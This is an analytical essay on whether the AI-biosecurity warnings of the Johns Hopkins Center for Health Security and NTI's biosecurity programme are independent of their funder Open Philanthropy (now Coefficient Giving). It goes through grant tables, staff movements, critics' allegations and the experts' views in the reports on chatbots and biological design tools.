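# Biosecurity Institutions' Warnings About AI, and Who Funds Them

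## The funder, the institutions and the dispute

Biosecurity is the work of preventing, detecting and responding to the deliberate or accidental release of dangerous biological agents. The field long predates worries about chatbots, and some of its older institutions now warn that AI could help people cause biological harm. Two that come up often are the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a university research centre, and the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington. Defenders of the concern treat these warnings as outside confirmation from specialists in epidemics and bioweapons. Critics answer that Open Philanthropy funds both institutions, along with a great deal of AI safety work, so the agreement may reflect little more than where the money came from.

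One worry is that a general chatbot might coach someone who lacks training. Another is that a biological AI model, which learns from data such as DNA or protein sequences, might help a trained person do something new. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins center said the concern was models for biological research, not off-the-shelf ChatGPT or Claude. Pannu and co-authors want to keep most biological data open and protect only the narrow band that would materially increase the potential for misuse. Anyone who attributes that position to its funding also has to explain why it would protect so little of the data.

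### Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became a separate organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), though its money still came overwhelmingly from Tuna and Moskovitz. For most of its history it operated "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025).

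The funder took the name Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In the announcement, chief executive Alexander Berger said it had given over $4 billion with Tuna and Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Other donors supplied more than $100 million in 2024 and over twice that in 2025 up to the announcement. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported at the time that most of the outside money went to global health, so Tuna and Moskovitz probably still provide most of the money for the biosecurity grants.

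Critics tie the funder to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. It took shape in Oxford and Silicon Valley in the 2010s around causes such as global poverty, animal welfare and infectious disease. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) describes how the movement's adherents later put more emphasis on humanity's long-term future and on what advanced AI might do to it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the effective altruism community itself among the things Open Philanthropy supports.

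The tie also shows in how the funder chooses causes. It judges them by importance, neglectedness and tractability, the criteria that effective altruists commonly use. Berger concedes that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is not very illuminating for a goal like lowering the probability of catastrophic bioterrorism, and that staff rely more on qualitative comparison. A programme officer's opinion of who thinks well about the risk therefore probably has a large influence on who gets funded.

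The funder has made more than 140 biosecurity grants totalling more than $260 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page. The work began five years before COVID-19, so around 2015. According to the page, AI and biotechnology could make future biological risks worse than natural disease, and human extinction is a possible outcome. Biosecurity accounts for 6 or 7 per cent of the funder's $4 billion in total giving. The biosecurity total is also less than the $330 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on preventing harms from future AI models by October 2023, by Matsakis's count. Even so, a grant that is small for the funder can make up a very large share of a recipient's budget.

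What the money buys varies a lot. Among 24 biosecurity grants that Open Philanthropy listed for roughly 2023 to 2025:

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SecureBio (three grants) | General support, pathogen detection and early warning | $8,000,000 |
| Council on Strategic Risks | Fellowships, policy and general operations | $6,530,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | General support | $5,119,246 |
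| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | General support | $4,600,000 |
| Exscientia | Antiviral drug research | $2,300,000 |
| University of Pretoria | Study of germicidal ultraviolet light | $754,525 |
| Effective Altruism UK | Biosecurity networking event | $7,500 |

None of the 24 titles mentions AI, but that doesn't rule out funding for AI work. A grant for an ultraviolet lamp study pays for that study, while a policy institute can spend a general support grant on whatever work its director considers important that year, including AI.

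The money has become harder to trace. The funder's staff used to publish notes from nearly every conversation they had with experts, but they said this "didn't scale well". Since the renaming, each fund shows its own featured grants instead of drawing on one central database, and it lists only donors who agree to be named.

### The charge and the replies

On 13 October 2023 Politico published an investigation by Brendan Bordelon, who covers the technology industry's lobbying. It was part of a series on the networks around AI safety and effective altruism, whose primary financial backer is Open Philanthropy, according to the forum page *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports Bordelon's finding that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional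 offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer's three top lieutenants on AI legislation in the Senate each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows non-profits to cover such salaries. Many of Bordelon's sources called the arrangement a conflict of interest, and critics feared that a focus on AI's long-term risks would divert Congress from more immediate rules that would restrict AI companies.

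That last fear rests on the funder's links to AI companies. Lazzaro described Open Philanthropy as tied to leading AI firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that it has funded research at both on making AI systems behave as intended. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy's published *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* covers conflicts in investigating and recommending grants. Such rules constrain the people who give the money, but they cannot show whether those who receive it still think freely.

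Two years later David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made almost the opposite complaint about the same donors. Roytburg reported that Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who traced more than $1 billion in spending on existential risk from AI to a small circle of philanthropists. Weiss-Blatt called Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest of them. The complaint in 2023 was that the money protected AI companies from regulation, while in 2025 it was that the money turned the public against AI and fed demands for regulation. It is hard to see how both could describe its main effect. Sacks's evidence of an effect was also thin. He cited a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China, against 39 per cent in the United States, saw more benefit than harm in AI, but many differences between the two countries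 besides Open Philanthropy's grants could explain that gap.

A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy replied to Fortune that AI has enormous potential and also poses unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum", and that the organisation supports nonpartisan work on managing them. The spokesperson was appealing to agreement, which is what is in dispute. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a better argument when he said that the fact that some wealthy people think a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". His logic is right, but by the same reasoning, agreement from people a donor pays may not be much evidence that the risk is serious.

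The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made the sharpest version of this charge against biosecurity research in *Propaganda or Science* (2023). 1a3orn read the papers behind a proposal to restrict the open release of highly capable AI models and found that the case rested on statements from Anthropic, whose data no outsider could see, and on one experiment without a control group. Without a control group, an experiment cannot measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with the resources they already have. 1a3orn wrote, "Almost all the bad papers that I look at are funded by Open Philanthropy."

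Several people who work in the field replied in the *Propaganda or Science* discussion, and some conceded points. One co-author of the policy paper accepted the criticism of the biorisk literature it cited. An employee of SecureBio, who disclosed Open Philanthropy funding, agreed that none of the papers showed that the language models of the time increased risk. The main defence was that the policy paper concerned future models and did not claim that existing ones were already too dangerous. A researcher who had spent a year and a half at a grantee organisation recalled only one case of Open Philanthropy asking for work on a specific topic. James Smith pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded researchers who argued that AI is not an important contributor to biological risk, and that 1a3orn had not cited their work.

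### What "independent" could mean

The institutions call themselves independent. In a joint response with NTI's biosecurity programme and two other bodies in April 2025, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security described its 25 years of work as "conducting independent research". Whether that is true depends on which of three things "independent" means.

"Independent" can mean free of the funder's money, which is the easiest meaning to check. Any body with an Open Philanthropy grant fails this test, including Johns Hopkins, NTI and RAND, the large American research organisation. The test is not always clear-cut, because Coefficient Giving now advises other donors, and a grant made on its advice may reach an institution under another donor's name.

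An institute can be independent in its judgement, meaning that its staff would publish the opposite conclusion if their evidence pointed that way, whoever paid. This kind of independence neither requires financial independence nor follows from it. Outsiders usually test it by checking the evidence themselves, but in biosecurity they often can't. The SecureBio employee argued that specialists base their views partly on things they can share and partly on things they think too dangerous to share. 1a3orn replied that an organisation which wants laws passed on the strength of secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, evidence and funding. Both points seem right. Readers who can't inspect the evidence have to judge how trustworthy its source is, which explains why funding attracts more scrutiny here than it would in a field with open data.

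Finally, it can mean that an institution reached its view from its own cases and experts, rather than from the same few papers and colleagues as everyone else. This is the meaning that matters when someone counts institutions. Ten institutions provide close to ten pieces of evidence if each investigated the question, but little more than one if they all read the same report.

The number of signatures on a statement doesn't show how many signatories reached its conclusions independently. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins, Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety all signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* in July 2025, and all three organisations have received money from Open Philanthropy. Other signatories work at a DNA manufacturer, a Korean technical university and the Indian Institute of Science.

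Membership of the effective altruism movement doesn't settle it either. For *Anonymous answers*, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement, asked senior biosecurity experts whether AI could supercharge biological risk. Some identified as effective altruists and some did not, and many of them disagreed with one another. Their disagreement counts against the idea that everyone in the field repeats the same position. But 80,000 Hours chose people it considered trustworthy, so the answers show the range of opinion only within a group selected by an effective altruist organisation.

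### Selection and influence

A funder and the institutions it funds can come to share a worry through selection, where the funder picks institutions that already agree with it, or through influence, where the money changes what an institution says or studies. The two look identical from outside, but they damage the evidence differently.

A funder that selects institutions which already share its opinion does not change their judgement, but it does distort the count of researchers who hold that opinion. Suppose ten equally large research groups work on biosecurity, and four of them think AI matters a great deal. A funder who agrees gives those four enough money to double their staff. Their share of the field's researchers rises from 40 per cent to 57 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind and the four groups' arguments are no better or worse than before. Someone who then surveys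 the literature will find a majority that the grants created.

Influence damages the testimony itself, even when the funder gives no instructions. A director who hopes for a renewed grant may drop the project most likely to annoy the funder, or hire the candidate whose interests match the next call for proposals, and may sincerely believe that quality was the reason. The grantee who recalled almost no requests from Open Philanthropy also denied that colleagues took up topics to please it. This is useful evidence that the funder didn't give instructions and that grantees didn't consciously flatter it, though it comes from one person with a stake in the answer. It has no bearing on selection, because a funder that chooses grantees who already share its views doesn't need to ask them for anything.

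An institution's warning is not evidence of risk if the institution would have issued it even had the risk been small, however eminent the people who signed it. 1a3orn accused Open Philanthropy of funding research with this problem, saying it was bound to reach the same result whatever the facts. Smith's counterexample, a funded study that came out the other way, refutes the strong form of that accusation but doesn't show how often such results occur.

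### Five questions for each institution

No single fact about an institution separates selection from influence, but five questions go some way towards it.

- **Did the concern come before the money?** If it did, selection is the likelier explanation. The question needs asking twice, once about engineered pathogens and once about AI. Open Philanthropy's biosecurity work began around 2015 and ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so an early grantee could hardly have worried about chatbots before its first grant. It could well have worried about deliberate misuse of biology.
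- **How large a share of the budget was it?** An institute that would close without the next grant is in a different position from one that would lose a project. Dollar totals mislead here, since $4 million might be most of a small group's income and a rounding error for a university.
- **Who paid for the AI work itself?** A grant for vaccine policy is weak grounds for discounting a report on AI that a government or another foundation financed. General support makes this hard to answer, because it can pay for part of everything.
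- **Which people moved between funder and grantee?** Shared staff carry assumptions with them and can undo a separate route even where no money changes hands. The same applies to moves between grantees and AI companies. Anjali Gopal, lead author of a SecureBio paper on the dangers of releasing future models openly, signed NTI's 2025 statement as an employee of Anthropic.
- **Does the institution publish findings that cut against alarm?** This comes closest to testing judgement directly. A body that has reported a null result, or argued that some feared use of AI is unrealistic, has shown that its conclusions can go either way. An absence of such findings is harder to read, because a body that studies a real danger carefully might also have few reassuring results to report.

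## The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security

The center worked on bioterrorism for 18 years before it took money from Open Philanthropy. It opened at Johns Hopkins in 1998, moved to the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center in 2003 and came back in early 2017, as the local news site Baltimore Fishbowl reported. In 2005 its staff ran Atlantic Storm, a tabletop exercise in which former senior officials played heads of state during a smallpox attack by terrorists. In 2015 they published a survey of experts on how likely a bioterrorist attack was, and the experts disagreed considerably. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017), which explains the funder's largest grant to the center up to then, lists both projects among the center's most valuable work.

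The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency supported the founding of the center's training fellowship, the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative, in 2012, according to a 2016 announcement by the center, then called the UPMC Center for Health Security. The Department of Defense paid for the first five years but did not plan to renew its funding, for reasons unrelated to the fellowship's quality, according to *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*, Open Philanthropy's page on the grant that kept the fellowship going.

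The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's work on AI began after the grants did. The earliest item in *AIxBio*, the center's own list of its work on AI and biotechnology, is testimony by its director in November 2023, seven years after the first grant. The timing isn't suspicious in itself, since ChatGPT was less than a year old, but it means the center's long record is much stronger evidence of its independence on bioterrorism than on AI.

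### The grants and the budget

Open Philanthropy made at least nine grants to the center between October 2016 and June 2024, totaling about $55.3 million. That is roughly a fifth of the funder's total reported spending on biosecurity.

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2016 | Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship, three years | $2,744,000 |
| January 2017 | General support and work on global catastrophic risks, three years | $16,000,000 |
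| June 2018 | Fellowship and panel at a synthetic biology conference | $127,600 |
| September 2019 | Biosecurity, global catastrophic risks and the fellowship, three years | $20,192,755 |
| February 2020 | Master's and PhD programme | $1,860,000 |
| September 2022 | Doctoral programme, three years | $3,908,161 |
| 2023 | Biosecurity and global catastrophic risks, three years | $10,000,000 |
| 2023 | Health Security Scholars | $381,220 |
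| June 2024 | Health Security Scholars | $86,981 |

The date of the 2022 grant comes from Longterm Wiki's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2026), a database that copies the funder's records. Good Ventures' *CHS* listing put the 2019 grant at $19.5 million, and Open Philanthropy updated the amount in July 2022.

The January 2017 grant changed the center's finances most. It provided $16 million over three years, or about $5.3 million a year. Open Philanthropy expected the center's annual budget to rise from $5.3 million to about $8 million, so the grant would supply about two-thirds of the total. The overlapping fellowship grant added another $0.9 million a year, which brought Open Philanthropy's share to 78 per cent if the $8 million already included that money, or 70 per cent if it did not.

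The budget was due to grow by $2.7 million a year, half the grant's annual amount, because the other half replaced existing income. About $1.3 million a year replaced unrestricted money from the Pittsburgh medical center. Another $1.5 million paid for staff time so that researchers could stop doing projects they considered less important. Most of those projects were presumably government contracts. If Open Philanthropy had declined to renew the grant in 2019, the center would have lost most of its budget after giving up some of the work that used to fund it.

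The dependence has probably fallen since. The 2019 grant was worth $6.7 million a year, while the 2023 grant was worth $3.3 million a year, or $4.6 million with the concurrent doctoral grant. In 2023 the center also won $23.5 million over five years from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for epidemic modelling, PMLive reported. That is $4.7 million a year if the CDC spreads it evenly, so Open Philanthropy's share would have been about half even if the center had no other funders.

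The center also had other funders. In October 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) announced that the CDC had chosen Johns Hopkins to run a regional preparedness center, with the health security center as one of two leaders. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity grantmaker, advised an outside donor to give the health security center $1,076,000 in general support, according to Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant*.

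The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists 19 funders and partners on its *Who We Are* page, including Coefficient Giving. Eight are US federal bodies, among them the Department of Defense, the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration. The others include the Gates Foundation, the Rockefeller Foundation, the World Health Organization and Taiwan's health ministry. None of the 19 is an AI company. The list gives no amounts, so it doesn't show Coefficient Giving's current share of the center's funding.

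### What the funder expected in 2017

Open Philanthropy presented the 2017 grant as a way to make the center more independent. It argued that heavy reliance on government grants and contracts had limited this independence, taken up senior staff's time and kept them from the projects they thought most important. Mostly unrestricted money, it said, would free them to make "more candid policy recommendations". This argument is reasonable. An institute that advises the government on biodefence while depending on government contracts also has a conflict of interest, and the grant reduced it.

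But Open Philanthropy also noted that the center ranked global catastrophic risks lower within biosecurity than Open Philanthropy did. In biology, the term means events severe enough to do lasting damage across the world. It includes more than existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or permanent collapse.

Under the grant, the center planned to devote about a third of its total funding and staff time to catastrophic risks and the rest to general health security and preparedness. Open Philanthropy thought the split was reasonable, partly because the systems that contain a small outbreak, such as disease surveillance and the distribution of medicines, also help stop a pandemic. It listed the fact that the center gave catastrophic risks lower priority among the risks to the grant's success. It wasn't very worried, because it intended to work with the center on choosing projects,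 and it described the center as "open to receiving ongoing input from us". The center's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's account before publication.

Open Philanthropy seems to have done more than choose a center that already shared its priorities, because it wrote down both a difference in priorities and how it planned to deal with it. This is good evidence that it expected to influence which subjects the center studied, but much weaker evidence about what the center concluded. Open Philanthropy also didn't state how much effort the center had put into catastrophic risks before 2017, so it is hard to judge how much the grant shifted the center's work.

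In *Open Philanthropy Project Awards $16 Million to Center for Health Security* (2017), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said its aims for the money included assessing how new technologies could reduce or increase serious biological risks. That aim was broad enough that it could later cover AI.

### Connell's allegation and the center's reply

Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University who had recently worked at the center, gave a harsher account of the funder's influence. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (Politico, 30 December 2023), she said her superiors kept pressing staff to work on global catastrophic biological risks, even at the expense of other subjects. She described an emphasis on "how issues could be characterized as catastrophic" that was explicitly meant to secure future grants from Open Philanthropy.

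Some of this could be ordinary grant management. A director who has told a funder that a third of staff time will go to catastrophic risks has to assign someone to work on them, and a researcher who would rather study something else will feel pressured. The remark about characterisation is more serious, because whether a threat could do lasting damage worldwide is a question of fact. Staff who call a threat catastrophic because a funder likes the word have changed a finding as well as a topic.

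Connell is only one witness, and a critic of effective altruism, which she called a "cult". But she had worked at the center, she made the charge under her own name, and the funder's own account of its plans makes it plausible. Two other biosecurity researchers, who saw little or no evidence that AI would significantly raise biological risks, spoke to Politico only anonymously because they feared retaliation from groups linked to effective altruism that fund their organisations.

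A spokesperson for the center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" the first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016. The spokesperson said that the center did not direct its work toward existential threats and that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to do so. The center had recently held one meeting on AI and biotechnology, the spokesperson added, which Open Philanthropy did not fund and which did not cover existential risks.

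The claim about timing is right for bioterrorism, as Atlantic Storm shows, but less convincing for catastrophic risks as a separate subject. In 2017 Open Philanthropy saw little to no recent work on those risks anywhere in the field, and it designated part of its grant for an initiative devoted to them.

The center's denial was about existential risk, whereas Connell had spoken of catastrophic risks. The 2017 grant page never uses the word "existential," which is consistent with the denial. But three of the grants, worth $46 million together, have "Global Catastrophic Risks" in their titles. The center could therefore truthfully deny taking money for existential risks while taking a great deal for work that included catastrophic ones. As Politico reported it, the reply did not address whether managers had pressed their staff.

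The AI meeting on 29 November 2023 brought together leading AI labs, executive branch officials and biosecurity experts, according to the center's announcement (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2023). The meeting summary, *Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2023), opens with AI risks that include "national security and catastrophic risks", which fits the spokesperson's careful wording. The statement about who paid for the meeting does not rule out indirect support from Open Philanthropy. The center held a three-year Open Philanthropy grant for its biosecurity work at the time, and such a grant can cover organisers' salaries even when somebody else pays for the event.

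The center's AI work then grew quickly, with eight policy documents and four publications listed for 2024 alone. Critics might attribute this to the funder's influence, but the government was also asking for advice. Nine of the 13 policy documents on the full list respond to official requests for comment, drafts or reports. The sceptics in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* would probably reply that staff funded by Open Philanthropy had helped to shape what officials were asking about. If they are right, government interest and the funder's influence aren't fully separate explanations for the center's turn to AI.

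### What the center argues about AI

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's main worry about AI is a pandemic. The center says governments should address at least two possible harms. AI might make it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, or it might make it easier to create new agents that could start pandemics in people, animals or plants. The center doesn't list human extinction, which Coefficient Giving's biosecurity page treats as a possible outcome.

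*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield et al., PLOS Computational Biology, May 2025) sets out the fullest version of the argument. Its last author is Tom Inglesby, the center's director. The paper starts from dual-use research, which has real benefits but which somebody could misuse. Scientists and US officials had already sorted such research into categories by danger, and the paper matches each category with the AI capabilities that would correspond to it.

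They want governments and developers to create standard tests for those capabilities and run them before releasing a model. Developers would decide in advance what result is unacceptable and what they will do if a model reaches it, such as limiting access to particular users or removing dangerous information from the model. The tests would measure capabilities rather than rely on a list of named pathogens. They argue that such lists miss new threats and that nobody can predict exactly how an attacker will try to misuse biology.

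The paper gives highest priority to capabilities that could help cause a pandemic, arguing that a toxin or a pathogen that doesn't spread between people can do great harm, but the harm is self-limiting, while a contagious pathogen can keep spreading. It acknowledges that this departs from traditional biosafety practice, which gives more attention to smaller and more common accidents. The ranking resembles Open Philanthropy's priorities, but US policy on pathogen research also gave pandemic potential the highest priority in 2024, so the center could have arrived at the same ranking without its funder's influence.

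The paper acknowledges that the evidence was thin. Most published studies had tested chatbots. The studies used differing assumptions and were too few and too limited to show much about later models. No study had measured how much a model trained on biological data adds to the risk, and no outside party had published a biosecurity assessment of one. Researchers had fully achieved and validated only one of the dangerous AI capabilities the paper gives as examples. According to the paper, test results showing that most biological models lack these capabilities "would be extremely informative".

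That openness to a reassuring answer counts in the center's favour, although no title on its AI list indicates an experiment measuring uplift. Pannu and colleagues make a good case for measuring the danger, but because they leave the answer open, their case is only weak evidence that the danger is large, whoever paid for it.

The center bases its claim that the danger is growing partly on statements from AI companies. In Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024), experts from OpenAI and RAND, among others, said that the language models of the time did not increase the risk of somebody making a bioweapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University stressed that producing one is complicated. Anita Cicero, the center's deputy director, said that "we need to listen to the AI developers" about what the next generation might do. Pannu and colleagues also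 cite developers' observations to explain why they expect exponential progress to continue. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) pointed out in a policy briefing that all the major frontier AI companies had emphasised the risk.

Listening to developers makes sense, because they see new models first. But it means that Johns Hopkins's warnings rely partly on what AI companies report, so the two aren't fully independent sources. Outsiders can't easily check the companies' reports, since some companies keep their biosecurity tests private for fear of spreading dangerous information. Pannu and colleagues suggest a secure system for companies to share the tests with one another and with governments. This would help officials, but the public would still have to trust the results without being able to check them.

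Agreement between institutions can mislead in the same way. *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) was written on behalf of the center, NTI's biosecurity programme, the Federation of American Scientists and the Scowcroft Institute of International Affairs, but at least three of its four named authors worked at Johns Hopkins.

The center's demands on AI are fairly narrow. Its 2025 briefing calls for "narrowly tailored" rules that would let beneficial models advance quickly while preventing mass-casualty events. The center's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024) advised the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's AI testing body, to develop a standard set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Pannu presented the center's case to a House subcommittee in December 2025. The testimony, *Examining Biosecurity at the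 Intersection of AI and Biology*, opened with AI's promise for health and biomedical research.

In 2026 the center focused more on the work that comes before testing a finished model. Pannu and co-authors proposed their data framework in February partly because, as Axios reported, training models on data that link a virus's genetics to traits such as how easily it spreads could make dangerous pathogens easier to design. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a 2026 paper on the center's list, concerns "upstream" reviews that weigh a biological model's risks against its benefits. Such reviews are difficult partly because the same model can help design a treatment for influenza or, if misused, help make a virus more dangerous.

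The center also published papers in 2026 on using AI to develop medical countermeasures and to strengthen health security. It has recently emphasised specialised biological models, whereas the danger thresholds published by OpenAI and Anthropic apply to their own general-purpose models. The center listens to the companies about how fast AI is improving but seems to have reached its own view of which models deserve the most scrutiny.

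## NTI's biosecurity programme and its 2023 report on AI

Former US senator Sam Nunn and the philanthropist Ted Turner founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in 2001 to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction. In 2004 it paid for a US National Academies study that identified seven kinds of experiment as deserving careful review before they begin, according to a September 2026 NTI article by Jake Jordan, who now leads the biosecurity programme. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to NTI 13 years after that study.

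NTI's biosecurity programme, NTI|bio, resembles the Johns Hopkins center in that its worry about the misuse of biology predates the funder, but its main report on AI came after more than six years of the funder's grants.

### Open Philanthropy's grants to NTI

Open Philanthropy made at least eight biosecurity grants to NTI between February 2017 and 2023, totaling $29.5 million. That is a little over half of what it gave the Johns Hopkins center.

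| Date | Purpose | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2017 | Planning for a Global Health Security Index | $476,859 |
| October 2017 | Biosecurity programme, three years | $6,000,000 |
| July 2018 | Global Health Security Index, two years | $3,556,773 |
| November 2018 | Global catastrophic biological risks, three years | $1,904,942 |
| February 2020 | Biosecurity programme, three years | $8,000,000 |
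| May 2020 | COVID-19 work | $500,000 |
| December 2021 | Global catastrophic biological risks, two years | $1,250,000 |
| 2023 | Biosecurity programme, three years | $7,831,500 |

Judging how much NTI|bio depended on this money would also require its total budget, which the grants don't reveal. In *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support*, its page on the October 2017 grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it thought NTI was unlikely to get substantial general support for biosecurity from anyone else over the next three years, though it expected some money for particular projects. If that was right, Open Philanthropy supplied most of the income that the programme could plan around. Other donors did pay for projects. NTI announced, for example, that the Robertson Foundation helped to finance the index, which assesses how well each country can prevent, detect and respond to serious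 biological events.

The October 2017 grant came with a more detailed plan than the general support Johns Hopkins received that year. The plan allocated about $2.1 million to staff, $2.65 million to direct project costs and $500,000 to overhead, leaving $750,000, an eighth of the total, for ideas that came up later. The funder's programme officer, Jaime Yassif, commented on NTI's budget and project outlines before the award. This is normal diligence, but it means the funder had seen and accepted most of the topics in advance. They included biosecurity work in China, international norms for research that people could misuse, and disease surveillance, but not AI.

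AI is also absent from the purposes Open Philanthropy gave for the 2023 grant, which were to safeguard gene synthesis, strengthen the international regime against biological weapons and build the field. The grant was worth $2.6 million a year, almost exactly as much as the February 2020 grant. If the funder had wanted to pay NTI to work more on AI, one might expect a larger grant or at least a mention of the subject. Still, NTI could have spent some of the money on AI.

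### Jaime Yassif's move from funder to grantee

Yassif was Open Philanthropy's first programme officer for biosecurity. She investigated its October 2017 grant to NTI, its 2018 grant for the index, and its $16 million grant to Johns Hopkins in 2017. When NTI announced the $1.9 million grant for work on catastrophic biological risks, it also announced that Yassif would join as a senior fellow to carry out projects the grant funded. According to Open Philanthropy, her colleague Claire Zabel, rather than Yassif, investigated that grant.

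Jaime Yassif joined NTI in 2019 and later became vice president in charge of its biosecurity programme, according to NTI's *Jaime Yassif, Ph.D., Named Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs*. She held that post when she co-wrote the 2023 report on AI. She stepped down at the end of 2025 and then advised the programme as a consultant.

This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy and NTI shared an outlook, and some evidence that Open Philanthropy changed what NTI worked on. In 2017 Open Philanthropy did not expect NTI to focus on catastrophic risks as much as Open Philanthropy did, and predicted only "a moderate level of engagement" with them. About a year later it funded a set of projects on those risks, and the person who had led its own biosecurity work came to run them. After that, Open Philanthropy would not have needed to press NTI to take the subject seriously.

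It is much weaker evidence of pressure over conclusions. Yassif had left Open Philanthropy about four years before the AI report came out. Her interest in the field also predated her work there. She had been a policy adviser at the US Department of Defense, and NTI's *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD* lists NTI itself among her earlier experience. Her views could easily have led her to the funder rather than come from it.

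Her career matters more to anyone who counts NTI and Johns Hopkins as separate voices. NTI says that she managed about $40 million in grants at Open Philanthropy. The two large NTI grants she investigated and the 2017 Johns Hopkins grant come to $25.6 million, nearly two-thirds of that sum. Open Philanthropy said it wanted to fund people and organisations that it found credible and that "share some of our biosecurity priorities". The two institutions also used Open Philanthropy's money to build the Global Health Security Index together, in partnership with the Economist Intelligence Unit. When they agree about AI, they do so as long-standing collaborators whom the same officer chose partly for their priorities.

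### Who contributed to the 2023 report

NTI published its report on AI, *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023), in October 2023. The report drew on interviews with more than 30 people who knew about AI, biosecurity, biological research or the governance of new technology. The first two authors came from outside NTI. Sarah Carter is a science policy consultant who has advised NTI on other projects, and Nicole Wheeler runs a research group at the University of Birmingham. The other three, including Yassif, worked for NTI|bio.

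The authors didn't explain how they chose the interviewees. In August 2023 they held an online workshop where interviewees and other experts discussed the preliminary findings. An appendix names 27 participants. Many were working biologists or software specialists at universities, biotechnology companies and public laboratories. Four worked for AI companies: two at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. At least four worked for organisations that had received Open Philanthropy money: RAND (whose chief executive, Jason Matheny, took part), the Council on Strategic Risks and the Johns Hopkins center.

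So the report drew on people other than grantees, and only a small minority came from AI companies. But without a selection method, nobody can tell whether the balance of opinion in the report matches the balance in the field, and "many experts" could mean many of the people NTI already knew.

The report's reviewers included James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, Ryan Ritterson of the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and unnamed staff at Google DeepMind. Diggans and Ritterson are also listed as participants, so they were not outside reviewers. DeepMind had an interest in what NTI recommended for AI developers. Its staff's comments aren't public, but the report includes a point that is awkward for large companies. A few experts warned that making many of the proposed safeguards compulsory might serve the commercial interests of the biggest chatbot developers, while the rules would burden academics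 and small firms.

### What the experts thought AI could do

Carter and colleagues treated three kinds of AI separately, and their evidence of danger differs a lot between them.

Nearly all the experts thought that a malicious person could use a chatbot to get information about causing biological harm, but they disagreed about how much that would matter. Some thought that chatbots added very little to what people could already find with a search engine. Chatbots also invented false information, which a novice might not notice. Other experts thought chatbots could help a beginner learn simple techniques, or help someone trained in one branch of biology move into another. Most doubted that the chatbots of 2023 would produce designs that posed risks beyond those already well established.

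Biological design tools are AI models that propose new proteins or other biological parts. Fewer people can use them than can use chatbots, but some experts thought they were more likely to yield an agent worse than anything found in nature. However, users of protein design tools interviewed for the report said that even in the most successful tasks, only 20 to 50 per cent of designs worked. Predicting how a whole pathogen would behave in a human population was far harder than predicting how one protein binds to another molecule. The most concrete near-term worry was that a design tool might produce a harmful protein that companies selling synthetic DNA would not recognise, because many of them check orders for similarity to known dangerous sequences.

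Few experts worried about automated laboratories. AI could already run some chemistry experiments from start to finish, but experiments on living systems had proved harder to automate. The main concerns were that automation might help a state weapons programme, or produce data that would make design tools more capable.

A diagram in the report contrasts chatbots, which increase the number of people who could do harm, with design tools, which increase the worst harm possible. NTI adapted it from a paper by Jonas Sandbrink of Oxford, who was also one of the report's participants, so the paper and the report are not independent sources for this distinction.

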